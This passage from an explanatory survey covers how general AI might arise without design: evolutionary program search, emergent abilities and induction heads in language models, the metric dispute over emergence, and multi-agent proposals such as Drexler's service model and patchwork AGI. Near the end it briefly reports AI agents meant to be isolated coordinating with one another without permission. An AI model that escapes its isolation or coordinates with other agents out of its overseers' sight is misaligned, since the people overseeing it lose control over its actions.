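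Clune adds that this is the only approach "we are certain can work", because on Earth it already has. The selection effect weakens that claim. Our existence proves that a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence, but not that it will do so on most attempts, or with an amount of computation that people could obtain. Clune calls the computation that evolution needed "unfathomable" and leaves open how to reduce it. His paper sets out a research programme and reports no system that completes it. Work on architectures and learning algorithms was decades old by 2019, but he found very little work on inventing environments, which he considered the hardest of the three. He expected, with high uncertainty, that this path would reach general AI before the manual one. He also thought it would probably produce a machine whose inner workings nobody understood.

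More recent work replaces blind mutation with a language model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that evolves computer programs this way. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. The language model then proposes changes to some of the better programs found so far, the evaluator scores the results, and only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool. The system also keeps some variety in the pool so that one early success does not crowd out the rest.

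According to a summary on the website BestHub, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20 percent. One improvement was on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions, for which it found an arrangement of 593. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among other uses of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that uses the same method and equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

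AlphaEvolve provides little evidence, though, about whether evolution can produce intelligence from nothing. An LLM generates its mutations, so most of the relevant knowledge is there before the search begins. A person also chooses the goal, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator. Writing a good evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions.

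## Abilities that appear in trained networks without being programmed

AlphaEvolve depends on a language model that can write code, a skill nobody programmed into it. The model's developers trained it chiefly to predict text. The same kind of training gives LLMs some ability to translate, add numbers and answer legal questions, which makes them the best available evidence that one simple goal can produce broad competence. Since 2022, researchers have debated whether such skills appear suddenly and whether anyone can predict them.

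### How predicting text can produce other skills

An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really does come next and computes an error, the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 nats. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Backpropagation then calculates, for every weight in the network, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much, and the program adjusts the weights accordingly. A full training run covers billions or trillions of tokens.

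This procedure includes no rules of grammar or arithmetic, but learning them helps to lower the loss. After "The keys to the old cabinet", the word "are" is more likely than "is". A network that had only learned which words usually follow "cabinet" would get this wrong, while weights that connect a verb to its subject lower the loss on every sentence with this structure. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and most of their sums presumably appear rarely or never in the training text, so weights that carry out addition will predict more answers than weights that store them. In a story where Anna leaves a letter in a drawer and Tom moves it to a shelf, later sentences about the letter are easier to predict if the network records where it is now.

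These examples show why such machinery would be useful, but not that training will find it. Training adjusts the weights in small steps from their current values, and a crude shortcut may lower the loss almost as well. The network's design also limits what it can learn. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks whose layers contain components called attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information from those with high weights. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes what researchers found when they examined the inner workings of very small transformers. With no attention layers, a transformer can learn only which token tends to follow which. With one layer, it can also learn patterns with a gap, in which a token earlier in the passage makes a certain pair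 of tokens more likely. With two layers, heads in the second can use the results of heads in the first, which makes much more general methods possible.

### Induction heads

The best-studied of these methods is a small circuit for continuing a pattern. If a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again, the circuit makes the network more likely to predict "Dursley" next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks the circuit's appearance during training.

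1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" now carries a record that "Mrs" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Mrs", with these records and gives a high weight to the position whose record matches.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, "Dursley", and so raises its probability of coming next.

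The circuit works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues tested for it with repeated strings of random tokens, where memorised phrases do not help. A single layer of ordinary attention cannot implement the circuit, because the induction head needs the record that a head in an earlier layer has written.

Continuing patterns is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a text to predict the later part while its weights stay fixed. This lets a user put two or three examples of a new task into a prompt and have the model complete a fourth. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th. A large difference means that the extra context helped a lot.

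Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gain from context was below 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means that, in the geometric average, the model gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. The final gain was much the same in small and large models. For a large model, the rise comes only 1 or 2 percent of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was big enough to leave a bump in the overall loss curve, where most new skills would be too small to see. The researchers call it a phase change and compare it to melting ice.

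The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* illustrates the change. After the window, a model predicted the end of "The Dursleys" far better, because the phrase occurs several times. It did worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A copying circuit should produce this mixture of gains and errors.

Induction heads and in-context learning appearing together does not prove that one causes the other, and most of the models had also seen the same text in the same order. So Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to let a head use information about the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. The team also removed attention heads from trained models. In small models built only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all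 the gain from context. For large models, they acknowledge that they had only correlations. They did find heads in a model with 13 billion parameters that passed the random-copying test and also performed subtler tasks, such as matching words across English, French and German, but a few chosen examples cannot show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

Simpler experiments have since shown the change more clearly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer trained to choose between two labels using examples in its input. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, no better than guessing, then jumped to 99.99 percent as the circuit formed. It also handled examples and pairs of labels that were not in its training data. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified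 the network and the task enough to analyse the change mathematically. They proved that training moves the weights within a space of only 19 dimensions, and in their experiments 3 of these accounted for the appearance of the induction head. The time it takes to appear grows with the square of the input's length.

### Abilities that only large models had

Olsson and colleagues tracked individual models during training. Other researchers compared finished models of different sizes, and their results started the dispute over emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. A skill that improves steadily with size does not meet this definition, even if nobody programmed it.

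Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance across a wide range of sizes and then rose.

| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, after extra training on intermediate steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Word problems in mathematics, with prompts to write out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
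| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

All of these models are now old, and the estimate for Grok 4 is 200 times the largest figure in the table. The arithmetic rows also show that a threshold depends on the method as much as on the task. Extra training on intermediate steps began to help with 8-digit sums at about a 3,500th of the computation that GPT-3 needed for 4- and 5-digit sums without it. Wei and colleagues note that better data could lower a threshold, and that another team soon produced instruction-following in smaller models than those they had listed.

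Experts badly misjudged how scale would affect performance on the word-sense test. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training goal was the cause, so they proposed building a different kind of model. PaLM later passed the test with the same general design and more computation.

Many of these abilities may rest on in-context learning, since the usual test puts a few solved examples in the prompt. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that Lu and colleagues removed the examples and retested four model families on 22 tasks. Scores fell to little better than guessing on all but two tasks, one testing memory and the other formal grammar. Berti and colleagues add that newer models have made this result less relevant.

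### The exact-match calculation

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that their evidence might be flawed, because a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide slow improvement. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo calculated this effect and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and that *p* rises smoothly as models grow. If the answer has *L* tokens, the test demands all of them, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is *p*^*L*. For ten tokens:

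| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five expected errors, but the exact-match score only creeps up to 11 percent. Going on to 0.95 removes another one and a half errors, and the score leaps by almost 50 points. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model whose true score is 0.001 will usually get none right, so it looks as if it cannot do the task at all. (Errors in real models are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede, but the curves have about the right shape.)

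"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether published jumps in ability depended on how answers were scored. GPT-3's jumps in arithmetic disappeared when the score counted wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers. Even under the original score, called exact match, the smallest models scored above chance when they were given many more test questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade, which gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. The paper also created a jump in a family of image networks by changing the score. Their error in reconstructing pictures fell steadily, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

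The multiple-choice result weakens Wei and colleagues' earlier argument that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain emergence. They had pointed out that many of their tasks required only a choice between options, but a slight shift in probability can move the correct option from second place to first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case. If Z is a model's continuous score at some scale and τ is the pass mark, the test measures only the probability that Z > τ, which can rise steeply while Z rises gradually.

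Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that LLMs cannot have them. Stanford HAI, their university's institute for AI, went further in a popular account, announcing that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable". That doesn't follow, because to forecast an exact-match score from a smooth curve, someone has to have thought of the task, measured per-token accuracy on it in smaller models, and found a trend that continues. Exact match is often the score that matters outside the laboratory, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

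Berti and colleagues also object to the evidence. They consider counting wrong tokens a strange way to grade arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token in four wrong but is off by 7,000. In the experiment with more test questions, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look gradual. Berti and colleagues also say that the automatic search of BIG-Bench counted a result as emergent only if its score for suddenness exceeded 100. Four models with accuracies of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would score 8.5 and so would not count.

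These objections count against the claim that nearly all the jumps are illusions, but they don't refute the calculation. Anyone who later claims that an ability appeared suddenly has to account for that calculation.

### Jumps on continuous measures

Sudden jumps in ability can appear even in scores that have no pass mark. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and colleagues (2024), who trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. Scores on two sets of exam questions still jumped when the researchers graded the models by the probability they gave to the correct option. On these and two sets of mathematics problems, performance stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then it improved sharply. The loss predicted scores well whatever the size of the model, which suggests that size matters mainly because it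 helps a network reach a lower loss.

A threshold in the loss helps forecasters somewhat, but they learn its value only after a model has crossed it. The threshold may also not apply to other data. Elhady and colleagues, also cited in the survey, found that two models had equal prediction error but very different abilities after a change in the kind of text.

Gu and colleagues (2025) found jumps in the loss. They mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, the model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, it began to learn them. They found a similar threshold in model size. Schaeffer and colleagues expected the loss to be smooth, so the pass mark of a test cannot explain this result.

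Newer work connects the jumps to mechanisms like the induction head. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, during training and across model sizes. The researchers could also bring out an ability before it would have appeared on its own by overwriting internal values in a few attention heads. This suggests that the other parts the ability needed were already in place and only one connection was missing.

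The same paper cites a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues, the quantization model, that would explain why the overall loss falls smoothly even if skills arrive abruptly. It proposes that a network learns many separate skills, each suddenly and at its own time. The loss averages over all of them, so it changes smoothly, much as a country's population does although every birth is a separate event. Schaeffer and colleagues found this idea interesting and thought that both explanations could be true of different abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, while others show up in continuous scores and in the network's internal representations. It is still unclear which of them reflect a real change of mechanism.

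Grokking is a kind of phase change that occurs without warning in the loss curve, after training appears to be finished. A network first memorises its training examples, so its training loss is almost zero, but it does badly on everything else. Much later, with training still running, it suddenly begins to get new examples right. Grokking was first seen in small networks doing modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that produced it on questions requiring several linked facts about the real world.

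### Two runs of the same recipe

A number called the seed determines a network's random initial weights, and training is very sensitive to them. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a study in which changing a single initial weight by about one part in ten billion could affect the result as much as choosing new random values for all of them.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows how the random seed affects the disputed curves of performance against model size. The researchers trained at least 200 small transformers at each size on counting and addition, changing only the seed, and tested them on longer problems than those used in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose smoothly with size.

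Suppose that many laboratories use the same training recipe, which succeeds in 20 percent of runs at one model size and 60 percent at the next. If each laboratory trains one model of each size, about 48 percent of them (0.8 × 0.6) will see the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, and will report a breakthrough. Another 12 percent will see both models succeed and report nothing unusual. In the remaining 40 percent, the larger model will fail.

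When the team repeated the experiment with 80 partly reset copies of small commercial language models, the two clusters remained under a continuous score, so a pass mark did not create them. The counting and addition results also still show a sharp change at the model size where a successful cluster first appears. The 2026 paper on attention patterns confirms the role of the seed in Pythia, a public family of language models. So for a developer that can afford only one run of its largest model, even a perfect theory of scaling might give only the odds that a particular ability will appear.

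Berti and colleagues also report contrary evidence from a large survey of models. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed public results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. The curves bend, level off and sometimes fall. This is a good reason not to base a theory on a handful of famous models. But it is weak evidence against jumps in individual models, because if models jump at different sizes, the change in their average performance will look gradual.

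Some researchers have looked for phase transitions in very small models, with less convincing results. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer of 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time. They report a distinct point at which its output changed from fragments to real words, although the loss curve showed no sign of it. They take this as evidence that such transitions are a general feature of training. But the exact-match calculation could also explain the change, because a five-letter word is correct only if all five letters are, so the number of correct words can rise sharply while accuracy on letters improves steadily. The small-network studies of induction heads are better evidence because they identify the circuit that forms when the jump occurs.

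Forecasting sudden gains in ability is still an unsolved problem in 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how unpredictable these gains are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. The report gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. In such cases, a trained model may already be able to do the task with the right prompt, and a test that uses the wrong one will miss the ability.

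### Not programmed, not predicted, sudden

People who call an ability emergent often mean all at once that nobody programmed it, that nobody predicted it, and that it appeared suddenly. The dispute over metrics concerns only prediction and suddenness. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured GPT-3's arithmetic with a different metric, the sudden jump became a smooth curve, but the curve still showed improvement at sums for which nobody had written any rules. Both sides can agree on that, whatever they think about whether such skills amount to intelligence.

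An ability can also appear suddenly and still be predictable. In the simplified network that Muşat and colleagues analysed, the induction head appears abruptly, but the time it takes to appear depends on the length of the input. A skill can also improve slowly throughout training and still surprise everyone if nobody thought to test for it. Wei and colleagues remark that the full range of tasks an LLM can do from a prompt is probably unknown.

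An ability that nobody programmed supports the claim that general intelligence could arise without anyone designing it, even if the ability develops gradually and its progress is publicly charted. Suddenness matters in practice because it affects how often developers have to test a model during training. A developer who checked a large model at each quarter of its training run would have found in-context learning already in place at the first check.

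## General capability from many limited agents

Induction heads form inside one network during one training run. General capability might also come from many separate programs that pass work to one another, each good at only a few kinds of task. No single program would be general, but a user could send the collection almost any task and get a good result. Research institutes work this way and solve problems that none of their employees could solve alone. But those employees already have general intelligence, so the comparison doesn't show whether narrow parts would be enough.

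### Intelligence as a stock of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the idea at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). His basic unit is the service, a program that does one limited job with limited resources. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. To translate very well, it might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

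Drexler uses the term Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) for a complete range of such services, including the development of new ones. He argues that if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can also automate the tasks that make up AI research, and that this will happen piece by piece. Some programs would interpret a client's request, and others would propose designs or build, test and monitor the result. If no existing service could do what a client wanted, the development services would produce one that could.

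Drexler remarks that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) means effectively the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). The definition of CAIS already includes every service, so anyone who claims that a single general agent could do more has to argue that CAIS is infeasible or incoherent. This is a fair point about the definition, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a collection of services, or whether people would prefer it to a single general system.

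The collection also needs a way to send each task to the right service, which Drexler considers central. He proposes representing tasks and services as points in a high-dimensional space, where similar tasks lie close together. A narrow service covers a small tile of this space and a broad one covers a large tile. A program would work out where a new task lies and look for the nearest services. Such searches were already fast when he wrote. He cites an algorithm that found 100 near neighbours among more than ten million points within milliseconds, on one processor. A task that fell into a gap between tiles would go to slower systems that train a new service on demand, with still more resource-intensive systems that carry out AI research as a further fallback.

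The scheme as a whole is a proposal, and little in it is accidental, since people and their development tools determine what each service is for. Drexler warns, however, that linked services might develop unintended behaviour like that of an agent with its own goals. He also expects people to build single general agents "unless actively prevented", because many want to and advanced services would make it easier.

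### The case for a single system

Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he accepts that services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. His doubts are about what happens after that.

He argues that many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He cannot see which service would hold that impression, or how it would pass the impression on to an essay-writing service. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, it is probably more efficient to build them once and merge the services.

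Ngo adds that networks trained as a whole tend to outperform systems whose parts and connections people designed. Developers could let training divide the work among the parts, but then nobody would know what each part was for. Calling those parts "services" would be like calling each lobe of the brain a service. The system would be a modular general intelligence without the well-understood components that made Drexler's model attractive.

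Large language models have since given both men some support. In a follow-up four years later, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler wrote that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though LLMs had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* is more critical. It still agrees with much of the 2019 report but argues that the report neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had left the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Ngo was closer to the truth on this point, since a foundation model lets developers train shared faculties only once.

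### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) revived the idea for networks of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and can use tools such as a search engine. They propose that general capability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is general, and call this patchwork AGI.

The argument that general capability could emerge from many limited agents starts from the observation that AI systems have uneven skills. The same model may solve a doctoral-level problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Developers increase this unevenness by adding scaffolding (instructions, tools and fixed procedures) that helps in one field and sometimes hurts in others. Two agents built on similar models can therefore have different strengths.

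Tomašev and colleagues also mention that most models could not finish long tasks. Task length is usually measured by how long a skilled person would need, and most models completed software tasks half the time only when they were shorter than three hours. The research organisation METR has since put a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more on this measure (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). As single models improve, they have less to gain from working in a group.

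The main example in Tomašev and colleagues' paper is a group of agents that writes a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for company filings and market news. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines everything into a summary. Tomašev and colleagues say that the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can. That is true of the agents as they describe them, but a developer could also give one agent the search engine, the document reader and the code interpreter. The example shows how a group could divide the work, but it doesn't show that a group is necessary.

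For such groups to form without a designer, agents have to find one another and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues imagine directories of skilled agents, and markets in which one agent buys a skill from another. They also emphasize shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent is a standard for messages between agents. Connecting every pair in a group of a hundred agents separately would take 4,950 connections, but with a common protocol each agent needs only one.

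Tomašev and colleagues argue that the best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialists and for systems that choose between models. How densely the agents connect depends on transaction costs, the expense and trouble of putting an agent to work. If these stay high, the network stays sparse and general capability comes later or not at all. If standards bring them close to zero, the network could become complex faster than anyone can develop safeguards. Firms often become less productive at first when they reorganise around a new technology, as happened with electricity, so adoption may start slowly and then speed up.

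The uneven skills, the protocols and some products that coordinate several agents already exist, but the rest is conjecture. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that general capability might build up gradually or arrive suddenly with a better orchestrator, the program that assigns the work. They think it might even appear without a central one. The network could also include people. If the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the whole as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. They support all this with argument and illustration, and say their framework is meant for a future network, not the present one.

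### How much depends on the router

Such a network would need a way to send each task to the right agent. For example, ten agents might each specialize in a different one of ten equal groups of tasks, solving 90 percent of the tasks in that group and none of the others. Each agent alone would solve 9 percent of all tasks. If a router picked the right agent 80 percent of the time, the network would solve 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent.

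| System | Share of all tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 9% |
| Ten agents, random router | 9% |
| Ten agents, router right 80% of the time | 72% |
| Ten flawless agents, router right 80% of the time | 80% |
| Ten agents, flawless router | 90% |
| Ten copies of one agent, flawless router | 9% |

If the router assigns tasks to agents at random, ten agents do no better than one, so the agents' skills alone do not make the collection general. Suppose the router picks the right agent 80 percent of the time and that agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, so that the collection completes 72 percent of its tasks. Making every agent flawless would raise that rate to 80 percent, while making the router flawless would raise it to 90 percent. However, the router does not help if all the agents have the same skills.

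The router probably doesn't have to be general itself for familiar tasks, because recognising a kind of task is often easier than doing it. A hospital receptionist can send a patient with a broken wrist to a surgeon without knowing how to set a bone. Drexler's search for the nearest service would work similarly, and few people would call that search general intelligence.

Many requests are harder, because someone has to break them into parts, put the parts in order and notice when a result is wrong. Suppose a task has four steps, each needing a different specialist, and the router still picks correctly 80 percent of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.72^4, or 27 percent. Even a flawless router would reach only 66 percent. Ngo thinks that combining modules for unfamiliar tasks would take a broad understanding of the world and the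 ability to make and monitor long plans. An overseer that could do all this would be close to a general intelligence. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too. The dispute would then return to whether such a system could compete with one trained as a whole.

Reliable checking can make up for poor routing. If it is easy to tell whether an answer is right, the collection can try agents in random order until one succeeds. In the example, this solves 90 percent of tasks with no skill at routing and takes an average of about six attempts per task. It works for code that has to pass a test, but not for advice on strategy, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

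The example also assumes that every task belongs to some agent's group. General intelligence includes learning new tasks, and a router has nowhere to send a task that no agent can do. Drexler's answer is a service that develops new services, but a program that could build a competent specialist for any new task would have most of what people mean by general intelligence. His model moves much of the difficulty into that service.

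### A mathematical argument for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems of specialised agents are a better path to general AI than ever larger single models. They rely on derivations, without experiments of their own. Their main result concerns how much data a learner needs. Suppose that the inputs as a whole can vary in D independent ways, but that they split into K separate tasks with only d kinds of variation each. With N training examples, and leaving out constants, the errors are roughly:

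single model: N^(−1/D)

specialists with a perfect router: K × (N/K)^(−1/d)

With D = 10, d = 2, K = 10 and a million examples, the single model's error is about 0.25 and the specialists' is about 0.03. To match the specialists, the single model would need 10^15 examples, a billion times as many.

The size of this advantage depends on a strong assumption that the single model must learn over the whole ten-dimensional space with no information about the structure of the tasks, while the specialists are given that structure. A large network might learn the structure during training and process different kinds of input differently. Some networks have a built-in mechanism for this called mixture of experts, in which an internal router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks. Liao and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a case of their routing model. If their result holds, it favours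 a division of labour, but that division could be inside a single model trained by one company.

Liao and colleagues also argue that a single model has to compromise, because the weights that are best for one task are not the best for another. They call this the "Average Trap". Their proof assumes that the error for each task is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point nearby. In real networks, many different sets of weights may do a task equally well, so one set might suit several tasks. They acknowledge that real error surfaces are not bowls, but maintain that the conclusion holds as long as the tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions.

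Liao and colleagues also assume a perfect router, but they estimate what happens without one. For a neural-network router, the rate of wrong choices grows with the square root of K/R, where R is the number of examples used to train the router. Going from ten agents to forty doubles the rate unless the router gets four times as much training data. They conclude that there is a best number of agents, beyond which routing mistakes outweigh the benefits of specialisation. But in their printed formula both parts of the error grow with the number of agents, so the best number would be one. Their conclusion could still hold if a finer division also makes each agent's task simpler, so that d falls as K rises. That is plausible, but the formula does not include it.

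### Teams against single models

Ten agents use roughly ten times as much computation as one. A fair comparison would give the single model the same amount, for instance by letting it make ten attempts or reason for ten times as long. The result would also help to explain why a team does well. A team whose members have different skills should keep its lead, since more attempts do not supply a missing skill, while a team of copies that divide the work should lose much of it.

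As far as is known, current teams consist mostly of copies sharing out the work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, observe that specialisation is often superficial. Developers typically take one general model and give each copy different instructions, or let the copies organise themselves. The gains therefore often come from working in parallel. Ten copies may finish a literature search in a fraction of the time one copy would need, but one copy could still do it. The report cites recent studies of how adding agents shortens the wait but increases the total amount of text processed, and how this trade-off depends on whether the task can be split.

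Genewein and colleagues leave open whether copies of one model can achieve more together than separately. They expect large groups of agents to have some advantages over human organisations, such as very fast communication. An AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. But Genewein and colleagues are writing about how AI might go from human-level general intelligence to superintelligence, so the agents they describe are already general. Even if they are right about these groups, it wouldn't follow that narrow agents can become general by joining together.

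Teams also fail often. Pan and colleagues (2025), cited by Liao and colleagues, traced failures mainly to poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and difficulty verifying results. Agashe and colleagues (2025), whom they also cite, found that LLMs struggle to coordinate when they must work out what a partner knows or intends. Liao and colleagues blame badly arranged connections and recommend adding agents that criticise or vote on results before an error spreads. They may be right, but their theorem predicts an advantage only for well-designed systems, and without a way to identify good designs in advance, almost any failure could be blamed on the design.

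The evidence on large open networks is weaker still. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can, across enough fields to count as general. They would also monitor how fast new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated had coordinated with one another in July. Those agents ran on models that were already general, so the episode is evidence that agents can organise themselves without permission, but not that general capability can arise from narrow parts.

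### What would make a network competent

Vinge's 1993 list included large computer networks that might "wake up". In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) similarly suggest that intelligence might emerge from interactions within distributed networks instead of belonging only to separate agents. Hillis's objection applies here too, because interaction alone gives no reason to expect thought.

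Training and natural selection both preserve changes that improve performance by some measure. On the internet, engineers keep equipment and protocols that deliver data quickly and reliably. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, survive if they spread and avoid removal. Like the self-copying programs in BFF, they would gain from reasoning only where it helped them spread. Neither pressure favours skill at law, chemistry or conversation.

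In a market of AI agents, customers pay for good work, so an agent that does its job badly loses business and a useful combination of agents gets hired again. Each customer wants only one task done, but together customers want almost everything that people can do. The market could therefore come to cover a very wide range of tasks without anyone aiming for that. This is the most plausible way for a network to acquire general capability unplanned.

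A market of narrow agents also has limits. Customers can reward only results they can judge, and somebody still has to supply the skills and match them to the tasks. The human economy covers a wide range of tasks in the same way, but it relies on people, who can learn new jobs and decide whom to hire. Customers might do much of the matching themselves, so part of the general intelligence would still be human. A company could take over that work by selling an orchestrator that accepts any request. Competition would then reward general competence directly, but the company would be trying to build that competence.

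## Arguments that software cannot become generally intelligent

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that software cannot have general intelligence. If they are right, evolution, training and trade among narrow agents cannot produce it in software. Other critics make weaker claims. Some accept that a computer could in principle think but hold that nobody could train one to do so in a realistic amount of time. Others doubt that the broad abilities of LLMs amount to intelligence.

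### The brain as a system beyond mathematics

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs Landgrebe and Smith's argument from their book. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer technology with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
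4. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in a way that predicts their behaviour.
5. Therefore nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with logic systems, which follow strict rules and are therefore almost exactly predictable. Complex systems are hard to predict for two reasons. Averaging over many moments or places loses information, and what happens next depends on a long history, not only on the last step or two. Conversation has both features. A remark may refer to something said an hour ago, and the average of a million other conversations gives little idea of what it means. A program that learns from examples needs examples that represent what it will meet later, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that no adequate collection of such examples could exist for language.

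They also reject approximate models, because the errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles at every step, an initial error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself after 20 steps. Measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this by only 10 steps.

They mean "impossible" strictly, and compare the problem to the halting problem. Mathematicians have proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. They also don't expect new mathematics to help. They say it would have to go further than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who ruled out such a revolution.

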